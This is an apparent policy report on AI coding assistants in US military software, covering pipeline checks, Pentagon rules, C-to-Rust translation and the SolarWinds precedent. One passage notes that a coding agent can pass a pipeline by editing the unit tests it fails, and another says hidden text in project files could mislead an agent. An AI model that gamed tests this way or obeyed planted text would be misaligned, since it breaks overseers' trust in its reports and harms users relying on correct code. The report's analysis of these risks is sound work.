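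The pipeline rechecks each live application at least once a week, according to Platform One's *DevSecOps Terms and Conditions*. This catches library flaws discovered after the application ships. The pipeline can also let through a version with known flaws if it carries less risk than the one in use, which is sensible, since blocking it would leave users with the riskier version.

These checks work well against known security flaws but do much less to catch a wrong number. If the developer types 152 instead of 125, the scanners find nothing. A unit test would catch the error only if the test contains the right figure, and the 80 percent rule counts the lines that tests run, whether or not the tests check the results. Platform One also lets each team decide what its tests of the whole application should cover.

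The reviewer of the merge request therefore has to catch the wrong number. Platform One expects somebody to review each change, but its approval guide bases mandatory approvals on scanner findings. It sets no minimum number of reviewers for a change with clean scans, so a busy team could approve the rotor change in seconds.

Only Platform One's staff may approve changes to the pipeline's jobs, so teams cannot switch off a scan they find annoying. The rule also protects against tampering with the build, the method used in the SolarWinds intrusion.

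### What each kind of assistant can read, write and run

The three broad kinds of coding assistant differ mainly in their access rights. The table lists the usual rights for each kind, which an administrator can restrict or expand.

| Assistant | Read | Write | Run | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line suggestions | The open file and sometimes related ones | Nothing until the developer accepts a suggestion | Nothing | Writes most of the code and judges each suggestion |
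| Whole-project editing | All the project's files | Many files in the developer's own copy | Usually nothing, or single commands that the developer approves | Reads a set of edits |
| Agent | The project, and often task lists, test results and documentation | Branches and merge requests | Tests, build tools and whatever else its account allows | Sets the task and reviews the result |

A line-suggestion assistant offers the rest of the line when the developer starts typing the new rotor interval. A whole-project assistant can find the interval in nine files and change it in all of them, including any that a person might miss. An agent can start from the written request, find and edit the files, run the tests, read the error messages, try again and open a merge request.

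Maryland DoIT's *AI Governance Card*, the state information technology department's guidance to agencies, similarly ties risk to autonomy. It rates line completion as the lowest risk because the developer is still the main author. It also holds developers fully responsible for the final code at every level, though that responsibility is easier to meet for a single line than for a 2,000-line merge request.

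Party Bus runs on software from GitLab, which sells assistants of all three kinds. According to GitLab's list of features, one turns a written request into a merge request and another reviews merge requests, so a team could use AI both to write a change and to review it. The jobs in *Pipeline Basics* include neither assistant, and it is unclear whether Party Bus teams can turn them on.

The harm a faulty agent can do depends on its account's permissions. If it works under the developer's login, it may have the developer's right to start a release. It is safer to give the agent its own account, which can open merge requests but not approve or release them. Even then, the agent can usually edit the unit tests. If a test expects 125 and the new code returns 152, the agent can make the pipeline pass by changing the test. A reviewer who reads the changed tests first is more likely to notice this,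 and a team could also keep its most important tests where the agent cannot edit them.

The pipeline also cannot control what happens before the merge request. An agent on a developer's computer runs its commands on the same machine as any files and passwords the developer keeps there, and text hidden in a project file could mislead the agent.

### The tools military developers have

In early 2026 the Pentagon had no standard coding assistant. On February 19 the CDAO and the Army published a call for commercial tools, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*. Officials wrote that developers lacked department-wide access to tools common in industry, and that this slowed software delivery.

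DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* describes the Pentagon's request for tools that work inside a developer's editor and agents that carry out several steps from the command line. The products had to have, or be able to get, approval to handle IL5 data, run on air-gapped networks if necessary, and mark which code AI had written. Companies had until March 6 to reply. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has chosen a supplier.

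Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder ‘Devin’ Aims to Modernize Government Systems* (2026) reported that the Army and Navy used products from the startup Cognition, whose agent Devin works on programming tasks in the background. The products run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Cognition's own.

Contractors also bring tools. Deloitte's *AI-Enabled Development Playbook*, an undated guide for the consulting firm's Army work, instructs developers to connect Codex, Claude Code or Copilot (assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub) to the project's code. It shows what one large contractor expects its staff to use, but not that the Army has approved each tool for every project.

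The military's publicly documented uses of AI coding assistants are mostly in business software. The U.S. Army's *Army business systems team earns top honors from Department of War* (2026) describes an award to a team that used AI in modernizing the Army's enterprise business systems. A fault in such software can delay a payment or misdirect spare parts, but people usually have time to correct it.

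### The rules since September 2026

The Pentagon's main rules on AI-written code are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on September 8. The instruction encourages developers to use AI but holds them responsible for the result, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input."

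- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- All AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write.
- Developers may put nonpublic Pentagon code only into AI tools that run on the Pentagon's own information systems and have its approval. Suppliers must guarantee that they will not train outside models on it.
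- Each project must keep a record of the models and versions that wrote or tested its software.

If one version of a model is found to have often mishandled dates, the Pentagon could use the record of models to look up which programs used that version. But the requirement applies to the project, not to each line of code, so the team would still have to search the whole program unless its tools had marked the AI-written parts, as requested in the February call.

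The instruction requires human approval only for critical functions, and each part of the Pentagon decides which functions those are. Code must be "explicitly reviewed" for subtle bugs and logical errors before it is added to a project, but outside the critical functions the reviewer need not be a person. The helicopter application is a scheduling tool, so an office might well class it as business software, yet an aircraft can crash if a worn rotor part stays in service too long. An office that sorts programs by type will miss such cases, so it would do better to ask what happens if a particular answer is wrong.

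The instruction covers national security systems and secret programs, but it exempts software funded from research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use. The exemption lets researchers try things quickly, but a prototype can accumulate AI-written code for years before the rules apply, and by then the people who set the tasks may have left.

### Flight, fire-control and guidance code

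Software that flies an aircraft, aims a gun or steers a missile has higher stakes than a maintenance application and also needs different testing. Party Bus tests a program by opening it at a web address and attacking it, which shows little about whether guidance code works. Guidance code runs on a small processor inside the weapon, must respond within a fixed fraction of a second, and needs testing with the real hardware or a good simulation of it.

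The Pentagon's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, an undated document labeled a draft, recommends AI for repetitive code, test outlines and documentation. But it advises against using AI to write executable code for login controls, encryption, or software tied to life, safety, weapons or "kinetic effects". AI may review such code after a person has written it.

It makes sense to treat AI that reviews code differently from AI that writes it. If an AI reviewer misses a bug in code that a person wrote, the program is no worse than it would have been without the AI, but a person has to find any bug that an AI author adds. A false alarm from the reviewer wastes some time, which matters on a small team but endangers nobody.

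The September instruction is looser because it lets AI change safety-critical functions if a person approves. It is binding and the other document is an unfinished draft, so a program office can probably use AI-written guidance code. The instruction is addressed to Pentagon organizations, so a weapon maker's duties depend on how its contract applies the rules.

The amount of AI-written code already in weapons is not public. Neither the instruction nor the draft names a flight-control, fire-control or guidance program that uses it. Weapon makers keep such code secret for good reasons, and when a company announces that its engineers use an assistant, outsiders cannot tell whether they use it for weapons or for other software, such as payroll. The record of models that the instruction requires would provide this information for each program, but only officials receive it, in a package of security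 evidence.

### Claude Code and the two designations

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed a gap in the law on coding tools. At the March hearing in California, the government's lawyers agreed that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a client note from the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes this to the rules behind the designation, which cover technology that a contractor buys for inclusion in a sensitive system but exclude equipment it acquires incidentally. When a contractor uses a coding assistant this way, the military receives only the code.

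The Pentagon could still have told its contractors not to use Claude for this work, but only under some other authority, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), a similar note from another firm, Wiley.

The exception fits the wording of the law but fits poorly with the government's fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to sabotage the military. An assistant under an ordinary commercial license normally runs on the vendor's servers, so the designation still allowed Claude where Anthropic had the most control over it, while excluding it where Anthropic had the least. The best defense of the exception is that people and scanners can inspect code before it runs, but nobody can inspect a live model's answers before it gives them.

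The second designation, under section 4713, is broader. A&O Shearman points to a contract clause that the government uses to enforce the 2018 supply chain law. The clause bars contractors from using a designated company's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, whether or not they deliver those products to the government. Contractors must look for such use, report it within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. On a strict reading, using Claude Code to write the Pentagon's software would count as prohibited use.

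In the spring it was unclear whether those duties had begun. The clause enforces formal exclusion orders under the 2018 law, and Wiley wrote in April that the government had not issued one against Anthropic. Since then, Judge Lin has struck down the first designation and the D.C. Circuit has upheld the second. The government's concession about coding tools applied only to the first designation, so contractors who use Claude Code on Pentagon work can no longer rely on that concession.

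A contractor that stops using Claude directly could still use it through another company's assistant. Cognition's products, for example, sent some of their requests to an Anthropic model in February. To avoid Claude, the contractor would have to ask the supplier which models it uses, and ask again whenever the supplier changes them.

If the September instruction allows nonpublic Pentagon code only in approved tools on the Pentagon's own systems, developers cannot send that code to any vendor's servers, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The rule mainly protects secrecy, but it also moves coding models to computers where the vendor has less control. It is less clear how the rule applies to a company that writes a commercial product with its own money and later sells it to the military, because the code did not belong to the Pentagon when the assistant worked on it.

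### Error rates

Error rates for AI-written code depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In 2025 the security firm Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 small programming tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution, and found a security flaw in 45 percent of the results. The figure is a poor guide to what current assistants produce, because the tasks did not ask for secure code, Veracode sells scanning software, and models have improved a great deal since. The Party Bus scanners also look for the kinds of flaws in the test, such as database queries that an outsider can hijack.

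Results on small test problems also provide little evidence about ordinary work, where colleagues review the code and then have to use it. One way to measure code quality there is to count how often developers later reverse a change. If a company used AI to double its merge requests and the share that developers later reversed did not rise, that would be encouraging for business software.

With twice as many changes, twice as many faulty ones would still get through. Reversals also reflect only the mistakes that somebody notices. A company whose customers use its software every day will soon hear about most of the serious ones, but an error in a rotor schedule that affects only aircraft with a particular older part could go unnoticed for a year.

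The Pentagon's draft cites productivity gains between 4 percent and 55 percent. The higher figure comes from a 2022 study by GitHub, which sells Copilot, and measures how fast people finished one task. The lower figure measures engineers' sustained output. Writing code is only part of the job, so a team that writes code much faster can still deliver only a little sooner.

### Reviewers as the scarce resource

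If a team's reviewers have 20 hours a week and receive 40 changes, they can spend half an hour on each. If AI doubles the number of changes, they have 15 minutes. Help Net Security's *GitLab Duo Agent Platform solves the AI paradox in software delivery* describes the same problem in industry, where backlogs of code reviews and security checks are growing. The article promotes GitLab's agents as the remedy, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the product.

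The Army is also using AI to review code. Under Project Gatekeeper, which it planned to start on October 23, companies can submit code to an isolated environment where AI scans it, even before they have a contract. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* that the Army wants companies to get an assessment and accreditation within minutes instead of months. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, argued that the alternative was worse because he was not always sure how vendors got their code onto the network. Officials insisted that the security requirements would stay the same.

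A scanner that answers in minutes helps honest companies fix their mistakes, but it could also let a dishonest company submit slightly different versions until one passed. The Army says it will fully monitor submissions, and a company that submits the same program many times should stand out. Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. If the model that scans the code comes from the same family as the model that wrote it, both may overlook the same error.

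Weapon code is harder to review than most code because fewer people are qualified to do it. A reviewer of guidance software has to understand the physics, the processor and the requirements as well as the programming language. People learn much of this by writing such code, and the Pentagon's draft warns that developers who hand design work to AI too early may lose the skill. A program office that let AI write most of its guidance code could save money for a few years but end up with no staff able to judge the code.

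Testing cannot easily make up for inadequate code review. If a missile passes all 50 of its test firings, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, because a missile with that failure rate would pass all 50 about one time in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). Simulations allow thousands more trials, but only under the conditions that the engineers thought to include. The military may also discover a fault in a missile only after firing it, when it is too late to reverse a bad update as a company can on its website.

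Formal methods, which the draft requires for weapon software, could reduce the reviewers' workload. Engineers write down exactly what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. An AI model could write both the code and the proof, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, regardless of who wrote them. People would then spend their time on the written requirements, which are often much shorter than the code. The proof doesn't protect against errors in the requirements, such as leaving out what the missile should do when its sensor ices over. The draft would rule out AI-written weapon code even with such a proof, while the September instruction would allow it once a person had approved it.

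## Translating old military code with AI

The shortage of qualified reviewers is worse for old software, because many of the people who wrote it have retired. The US armed forces still run programs in COBOL, a business language from 1959, and Fortran, which engineers use for calculation. Some aircraft and weapons use JOVIAL, an Air Force language of the 1960s, or Ada, which the Pentagon commissioned in the 1970s to replace hundreds of other languages. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said that the Defense Department's long-lived systems "disproportionately depend" on languages like C, which also dates from the 1970s.

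The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, and about 80 percent of that goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025). In July 2025 GAO listed the 11 most critical old systems in need of modernization. The oldest is a 60-year-old Pentagon system, MeriTalk reported. GAO found that its hardware and software were still supported but that it used outdated languages, and ExecutiveGov noted that the department had no plan to modernize it. An earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's business systems were 17 years old on average, according to The Stack. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) put the cost of maintaining the Pentagon's business programs at $10.9 billion over three fiscal years, which excludes the software inside weapons.

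The main difficulty with COBOL is finding people who can read it. C also has a security problem. A C program can write past the end of its reserved memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the computer. Wallach (2026), a DARPA program manager, said in the talk *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows involve memory flaws in C or its relative C++. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these flaws because its compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, rejects code that could cause them. Wallach cited an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

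### One translation, step by step

In August 2026, Intel published *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), which describes in detail how the company's tool translated a command-line program built on libgit2, a C library for tracking changes to source code.

Translating an old program begins with working out what it does. Old programs often have few tests and outdated manuals, so the code may be the only reliable record of what the program does. Intel's tool uses ordinary software, not a language model, to map which parts of the program use which others.

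The tool then splits the program, in this case into about 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables. A group of 133 referred to one another in a loop, so the model had to translate them together.

For each piece, the model receives the C code, the relevant Rust it has already written, and examples of how the rest of the program uses that piece. The tool compiles the result with everything translated so far, and if the compiler rejects it, the model tries again. No piece failed more than four times in a row. Each piece cost about 55 cents to translate, and the full 112,000 lines of C cost roughly $2,500.

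The last step is to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Intel left the existing tests out of the translation to find out how hard it would be to repair the program afterwards. The Rust version compiled and contained no "unsafe" code, which is code that can perform operations the compiler cannot check. Its help command worked, but the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the values stored there.

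Fixing that command took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 in model fees, after which it gave exactly the right output on one large project. However, the engineers had closely checked only one of many commands. The $1,000-a-line estimate presumably includes testing and approval, so translation at two cents a line will save much less than it seems to unless checking also becomes cheaper.

### DARPA's TRACTOR program

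Intel did this work for TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a program that DARPA announced in July 2024. Six teams started in June 2025. The goal is to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer (DARPA, *TRACTOR*). Participants include Aarno Labs, a small research company (Aarno Labs, 2025), and a group of four universities that received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

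MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a Pentagon-funded research center, tests the teams' tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. The laboratory collects C programs, writes test inputs for each, and records the C version's output, error messages and changes to files. A translation tool receives the C code but not the tests. Its Rust version counts as correct if it matches these results on every test. The laboratory also measures speed, readability and the amount of unsafe code. It does not claim that a program that passes is mathematically equivalent to the original.

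The programs to be translated get harder as TRACTOR goes on. The early ones are mostly short and avoid features that are difficult to express in Rust, while the largest so far, a modified libgit2, has about 100,000 lines. On the early set, the teams passed 82.2 percent of cases on average, ranging from 48.0 to 98.7 percent, according to *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on another translator that cites TRACTOR's evaluation report. DARPA's evaluators reported that only one team came close to translating libgit2 correctly. That team used ACTOR, a tool that Schesch and Ernst developed with DARPA funding and describe in *Agentic C to Rust translation* (2026).

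TRACTOR covers only C, and other languages pose different problems. Little JOVIAL code is public, so models have probably learned less about it. An old JOVIAL program may also need a processor that is no longer made, and without that processor or an accurate emulator, engineers cannot run the program to compare it with its translation. COBOL normally cuts off extra decimal places unless the programmer specifies rounding, so a translation that rounds could change a soldier's pay by a cent.

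The Army has already used AI to help modernize its enterprise business systems. Business software is a sensible place to start because an office can run the old and new payroll programs side by side for several months and compare every payment. Missile software cannot be tested this way because there are few real firings to compare.

### A quirk that other code needs

Suppose a radar station's computer counts the milliseconds since someone switched it on. It stores the count as a 32-bit number, which can go no higher than 4,294,967,295, so after almost 50 days the counter starts again from zero. A C function works out the age of the last reading from a sensor:

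```c
uint32_t age(uint32_t now, uint32_t last) { return now - last; }
```

An alarm sounds if the last reading is more than 500 milliseconds old. The program calculates the age as `now - last`. If the counter restarted just after the last reading, `now` is smaller than `last` and the difference is negative, which an unsigned integer cannot hold. In C, the result wraps around to the correct age. The alarm depends on that behavior, but the programmer may never have written a comment about it.

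A translator could easily mistake the negative difference for a bug and "fix" it in Rust:

```rust
fn age(now: u32, last: u32) -> u32 { now.saturating_sub(last) }
```

This version returns zero whenever the answer would be negative. Rust's `wrapping_sub` would have kept the old behavior.

| `now` | `last` | Original C | "Fixed" Rust | Faithful Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
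| 5,000 | 4,200 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 100 | 4,294,967,200 | 196 | 0 | 196 |
| 60,000 | 4,294,967,200 | 60,096 | 0 | 60,096 |

In the last row, the sensor has sent nothing for a minute. The C program sounds the alarm, but the "fixed" program treats the last reading as new and would keep doing so for almost 50 days.

A test based on a day of recorded data would probably miss the change, because the counter seldom restarts on any given day. Testing random pairs of numbers from the full range would reveal it almost immediately, since `now` is the smaller number in about half of them. Measuring code coverage would not help, because the function has only one path and a single test covers it.

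Writing plain `now - last` in Rust causes a different problem. By default, a negative result stops the program in a debug build, which developers use for testing, but wraps around in a release build, as it does in C. A team that tests one build and ships the other can therefore miss the difference.

ACTOR's instructions address this danger with the rule "Do NOT fix bugs in the original C code". This is a sensible default because a translator seldom has enough information to tell a bug from a feature. But some C code has no defined behavior to preserve. If the programmer had used signed numbers, which can be negative, the C standard would not define what happens when a result is too large to store. Old code may still rely on what one compiler did. Lincoln Laboratory excludes tests with known undefined behavior from its automatic scores, although Okhravi and colleagues regard silently changing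 a function's behavior as the worst way to handle such code.

Subtraction below zero has also given TRACTOR's teams trouble. Only two of the six passed the test programs on integer underflow, according to *ORBIT*.

### From compiling to correct

Schesch and Ernst ran several translators on 338 TRACTOR test cases. ACTOR is an agent that translates a whole project and then writes its own tests to compare the Rust translation with the original C.

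| Translator | Compiled | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| ACTOR | 338 | 325 |
| ACTOR without its testing step | 337 | 230 |
| C2Rust, which uses fixed rules and no AI | 205 | 204 |
| GPT-5.4, one request per program | 189 | 154 |

These totals favor ACTOR because 128 of the cases are configurations of one digital-signature program that C2Rust could not handle. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR passed 197. C2Rust copies the C almost line by line, which preserves its quirks but also many of its safety problems. About 70 percent of C2Rust's output was unsafe code, compared with 50 percent of ACTOR's. Some of ACTOR's unsafe code is there because the tests require many translations to work as direct replacements for C libraries.

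AI translators have improved quickly. On *CRUST-Bench*, a collection of 100 C projects, the best model in the original 2025 study solved 15 percent of the tasks in one attempt. ACTOR, a later translator, passed the tests for 56 of the 87 projects that had usable ones, without seeing those tests.

For larger programs, passing the supplied tests can overstate how well a translation works. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, translated six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, each of which runs code in another language. All six translations passed every test the translation system had been given, but only 62 to 92 percent of new tests. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost between $460 and $1,780. Translation still improved security. When the researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into one of the C programs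 and translated it, the memory flaws disappeared.

In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) ran translations from eleven AI systems against the original C on new inputs and found that every system had released faulty translations. Of the 160 defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and for 81 of these the checks had never compared the two programs on an input that would show the fault.

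The real number of defects is probably higher, because the tests miss some. When Hassnain planted bugs in correct translations, the tests caught between 20 and 91 percent of them, depending on the system. Several of the systems date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But ACTOR is recent, and 36 of its 149 translations in the study had defects, including 26 that had passed TRACTOR's tests.

Some defects would matter only on unusual inputs, and Schesch and Ernst argue that in several of their failed cases the Rust behaves better than the C. That may be true of a program by itself, but in an old military system another program may have depended on the worse behavior for 30 years.

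### Machine-checked proof

A proof of equivalence covers every input without testing each one. A checker analyzes the two functions as formulas and either confirms that they always agree or produces an input on which they differ. The radar function has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and a modern checker could check all of them in seconds. It would reject the "fixed" version and supply a pair of numbers that shows why.

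Proof works best on small functions with simple data. Loops are harder, because many checkers examine only a limited number of repetitions, and a fault may appear in a later one. Programs that do several things at once are harder still, since the result can depend on which task finishes first. The research company Galois leads a TRACTOR team working on that problem, and its *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool meant to prove that such programs behave the same in C and Rust.

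A proof tool can also report success without comparing the translation to the original code. VERT, one of the translators in Hassnain's study, accepted a Rust translation of a C function that computes n(2n − 1). The Rust computed n², so for 3 it returned 9 instead of 15. VERT's records showed that the translation had passed a formal checker, but the checker had stopped before reaching the comparison. The same was true of all 90 passes that VERT recorded from that checker. Engineers can detect this problem by giving the checker translations they know to be wrong, but Hassnain found reports of this test for only one of the 34 systems surveyed.

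Proving software correct has historically taken a lot of work. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into reusable tools and methods. At that rate a 100,000-line program would need around 230 person-years. Proving that a translation is equivalent to the old program should take much less work today, because AI can write much of the proof and the old program can serve as the specification.

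Even a complete proof would usually not cover timing. Most of the interpreters that Wang and colleagues translated took a median of 1.28 to 1.51 times as long to run as the originals. That delay is acceptable in an office program, but a guidance program that must respond within a few milliseconds might miss its deadline even if all its answers are correct.

For most old software, the practical choice is to formally verify the small functions that lives depend on and test the rest heavily. Good tests are getting cheaper. Arvinte and Cornelius had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries, at an average cost of about $13 per library. The tests exercised 88 percent of the code's branches on average and worked about as well as expert-written ones when the AI translator used them to correct its own output. That percentage doesn't measure how well the tests check code without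 branches, such as the radar function.

### The same mistake in unrelated systems

People make plenty of mistakes when translating code. They translated the tests in CRUST-Bench from C to Rust, and 13 of the 100 sets contained errors. A single model that rewrites 50 unrelated programs may make fewer mistakes than 50 teams would, but it is likely to repeat some of them across all 50.

ACTOR's output already shows this pattern. About half of the 57 defects that Hassnain found in it came from reading numbers. C's standard functions read the text " 12", with a leading space, as the number 12, while the usual Rust function rejects it. The error appeared across unrelated programs, and it was the only kind of difference from the C original in 14 of the 26 faulty translations that had passed TRACTOR's tests. Old data files often store numbers in fixed-width columns padded with spaces, so a supply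 program and a personnel program translated by the same model could both start rejecting valid records, and the two offices might not realize that they had the same fault.

Checking one model's translation with a second model would help only partly, because models learn from much of the same public code. Having the translating model write the tests is an even weaker check. Schesch and Ernst note that ACTOR's tests tend to cover the parts of the C program that the agent already understands, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both the translation and the tests.

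An engineer who had maintained the radar station for 20 years might see the danger in `saturating_sub` immediately, but such engineers are becoming scarce. GAO warns that the supply of programmers who know COBOL and assembly language is shrinking, and the same is likely true of JOVIAL. A younger reviewer would see a tidy function that compiles, passes its tests and appears to prevent an error.

Before these engineers retire, the Pentagon could ask them to write tests for the quirks they remember. The test for the radar counter is one line long and would work on later translations from any model. Without it, the old program's behavior may be the only remaining record of that quirk.

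Repeated errors are at least easier to find after the first one. When someone finds the number-reading fault in one program, engineers can search every other translation for the same function call, whereas they would have to find 50 different human errors one by one. The record of models that the Pentagon now requires for each project would show them which projects to search. The same search would help with a deliberately planted flaw, if anyone recognized it. Engineers need the original to confirm a suspected fault, so the old program, its compiler and a machine to run them would be worth keeping for years after the Rust version takes over.

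## The SolarWinds compromise as a precedent

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers got into US government networks through a routine software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company. They had hidden a back door, code that gives an outsider access, in its program Orion, which monitors and manages the devices on a network. This remains the best-documented attack on the US government through a trusted supplier, so it is a natural case for testing fears about AI vendors.

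### How the back door got into Orion

The intruders were inside SolarWinds by January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), which attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Cybersecurity Dive had previously reported an estimate of September 2019. SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in. Its investigators thought the intruders had most likely exploited an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed a password or tricked an employee. For at least nine months they studied the company's systems, read staff email and copied files that probably included source code.

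In October 2019, the intruders ran a test. SolarWinds unknowingly sent its customers an update containing their trial code, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported, and nobody noticed.

The real attack began in February 2020 with Sunspot, a program that the intruders planted on the server where SolarWinds built Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes how it worked:

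1. Sunspot checked every second whether the server had started compiling a program, and whether that program was Orion.
2. It confirmed that one particular source file was the version it was designed to replace. A mismatch could have broken the build and led developers to investigate.
3. It swapped the file for a version containing the back door, called Sunburst, and the server compiled Orion as usual.
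4. When the compiler finished, Sunspot put the original file back.

The attackers did not alter SolarWinds' stored source code, so a reviewer who read every proposed change to Orion, as Platform One expects its own teams to do, would not have seen the malicious code.

SolarWinds then signed the finished program. A digital signature is a code that a company computes from a file with a secret key. Customers' computers use it to check that the file came from the company and that nobody has altered it. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the report that revealed the campaign, analyzes an infected file that SolarWinds signed on March 24, 2020. The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June, but the infected versions stayed on customers' servers.

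After installation, Sunburst did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then searched for security tools, disabled some of them, and stayed inactive while certain others were running. If these checks found no problem, it contacted the intruders' server, disguising the traffic as Orion usage reports. The address it looked up encoded the name of the victim's network, so the intruders could choose whom to pursue. Certain replies to that lookup permanently disabled the back door. Once the intruders had working login details for a network they wanted, they routinely deleted the back door.

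### From 18,000 organizations to about 100

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had used Sunburst to hack fewer than 100 of them, though news reports often gave 18,000 as the number of victims. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the back door couldn't reach its operators. The intruders probably had no interest in most of the rest.

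The government's count is slightly higher. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (MeriTalk). *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reports that they had complete access to files and email there. A month later, the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021) still gave nine agencies. Both counts can be right, because SolarWinds was counting only customers hacked through Sunburst, whereas the government was describing the whole campaign. Orion was not the intruders' only way in, according to the US findings summarized in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert*.

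The intruders' restraint helped them stay hidden, because every further break-in would have given a defender another chance to notice something odd.

### What happened on defense networks

The Pentagon had 1,500 copies of Orion, and 560 of them contained the back door. David McKeown, its chief information security officer, gave these figures at an April 2021 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Future Cybersecurity Architectures* (2021). The Pentagon's staff searched the records from their network sensors, sent teams to examine a few sites more closely, and found no sign that anyone had used the back door. The Record's *Cyber Command* quotes Dave Frederick, an official of the command that defends military networks, as saying the command's defenses had kept the intruders from advancing beyond a "toehold". The New York Times had reported in December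 2020 that the intruders had compromised parts of the Pentagon, but the extent was unclear.

The official account is probably right, since it rests on months of searching done after the Times published its report. But investigators could find only recorded activity, and the intruders removed traces of theirs. GAO found that federal agencies had kept differing amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

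It is also unclear why the intruders got no further, since the Pentagon was an obvious target for Russian intelligence. Federal News Network reported that Rob Joyce of the NSA credited a central command that can order every part of the Pentagon to fix a flaw and report back. That better explains a quick cleanup in December than why the intruders got no further in the months before. The Pentagon may have blocked Sunburst's outgoing traffic, or the intruders may have held back because they thought getting caught there would end the whole campaign.

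Less is known about defense contractors. At a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2021 (*Senate Hearing 117-930*), Rear Admiral William Chase said that 37 companies had made 44 reports of exposure to the infected software. He could not say how many involved an actual intrusion. He also said that adversaries had generally had much more success against contractors' unclassified networks than against the Pentagon's own. AI companies that work for the military are in a similar position because they train their models outside its networks.

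### Why the checks missed it

The infected update had a valid signature, and the SANS Institute's *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* found no sign that the intruders had stolen the means to forge it. They didn't need to, because SolarWinds signed the altered program itself. A signature proves which company released a file, but not whether intruders had access to that company's build server. Customers who installed updates promptly, which is normally good practice, were more likely to receive the back door.

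Orion also had wide access once installed. Network management software has to connect to the network's devices, often with administrator passwords, so defenders have little reason to worry when it contacts hundreds of machines. McKeown, Joyce and Chase (2021) wrote in *Future Cybersecurity Architectures* that organizations typically trust such products inside their networks, which makes the products attractive targets.

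FireEye, a private security firm that was itself a victim, discovered the compromise. In late November 2020 it investigated an alert that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. More than 100 of its staff worked on the case, and it published its findings on December 13, almost nine months after SolarWinds had signed the infected file.

Senator Mark Warner complained that the government's own multibillion-dollar defenses had not detected the hack, according to The Washington Times (2021). SC Media reported that SolarWinds had received two customer inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack. Other victims probably had similar clues, but few of them employ people whose full-time job is to recognize an intrusion.

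### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike, the firm that had analyzed Sunspot, later released a bad update by accident, and it spread much further and faster. The company's security program, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows and receives small files, often several times a day, that describe new attack methods to look for. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Falcon read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the file before releasing it, but a bug in the checking tool let the file through.

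The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Most of them crashed again at every restart, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. CrowdStrike said that about 97 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by July 25 and about 99 percent by July 29. Delta Air Lines canceled roughly 7,000 flights in the meantime.

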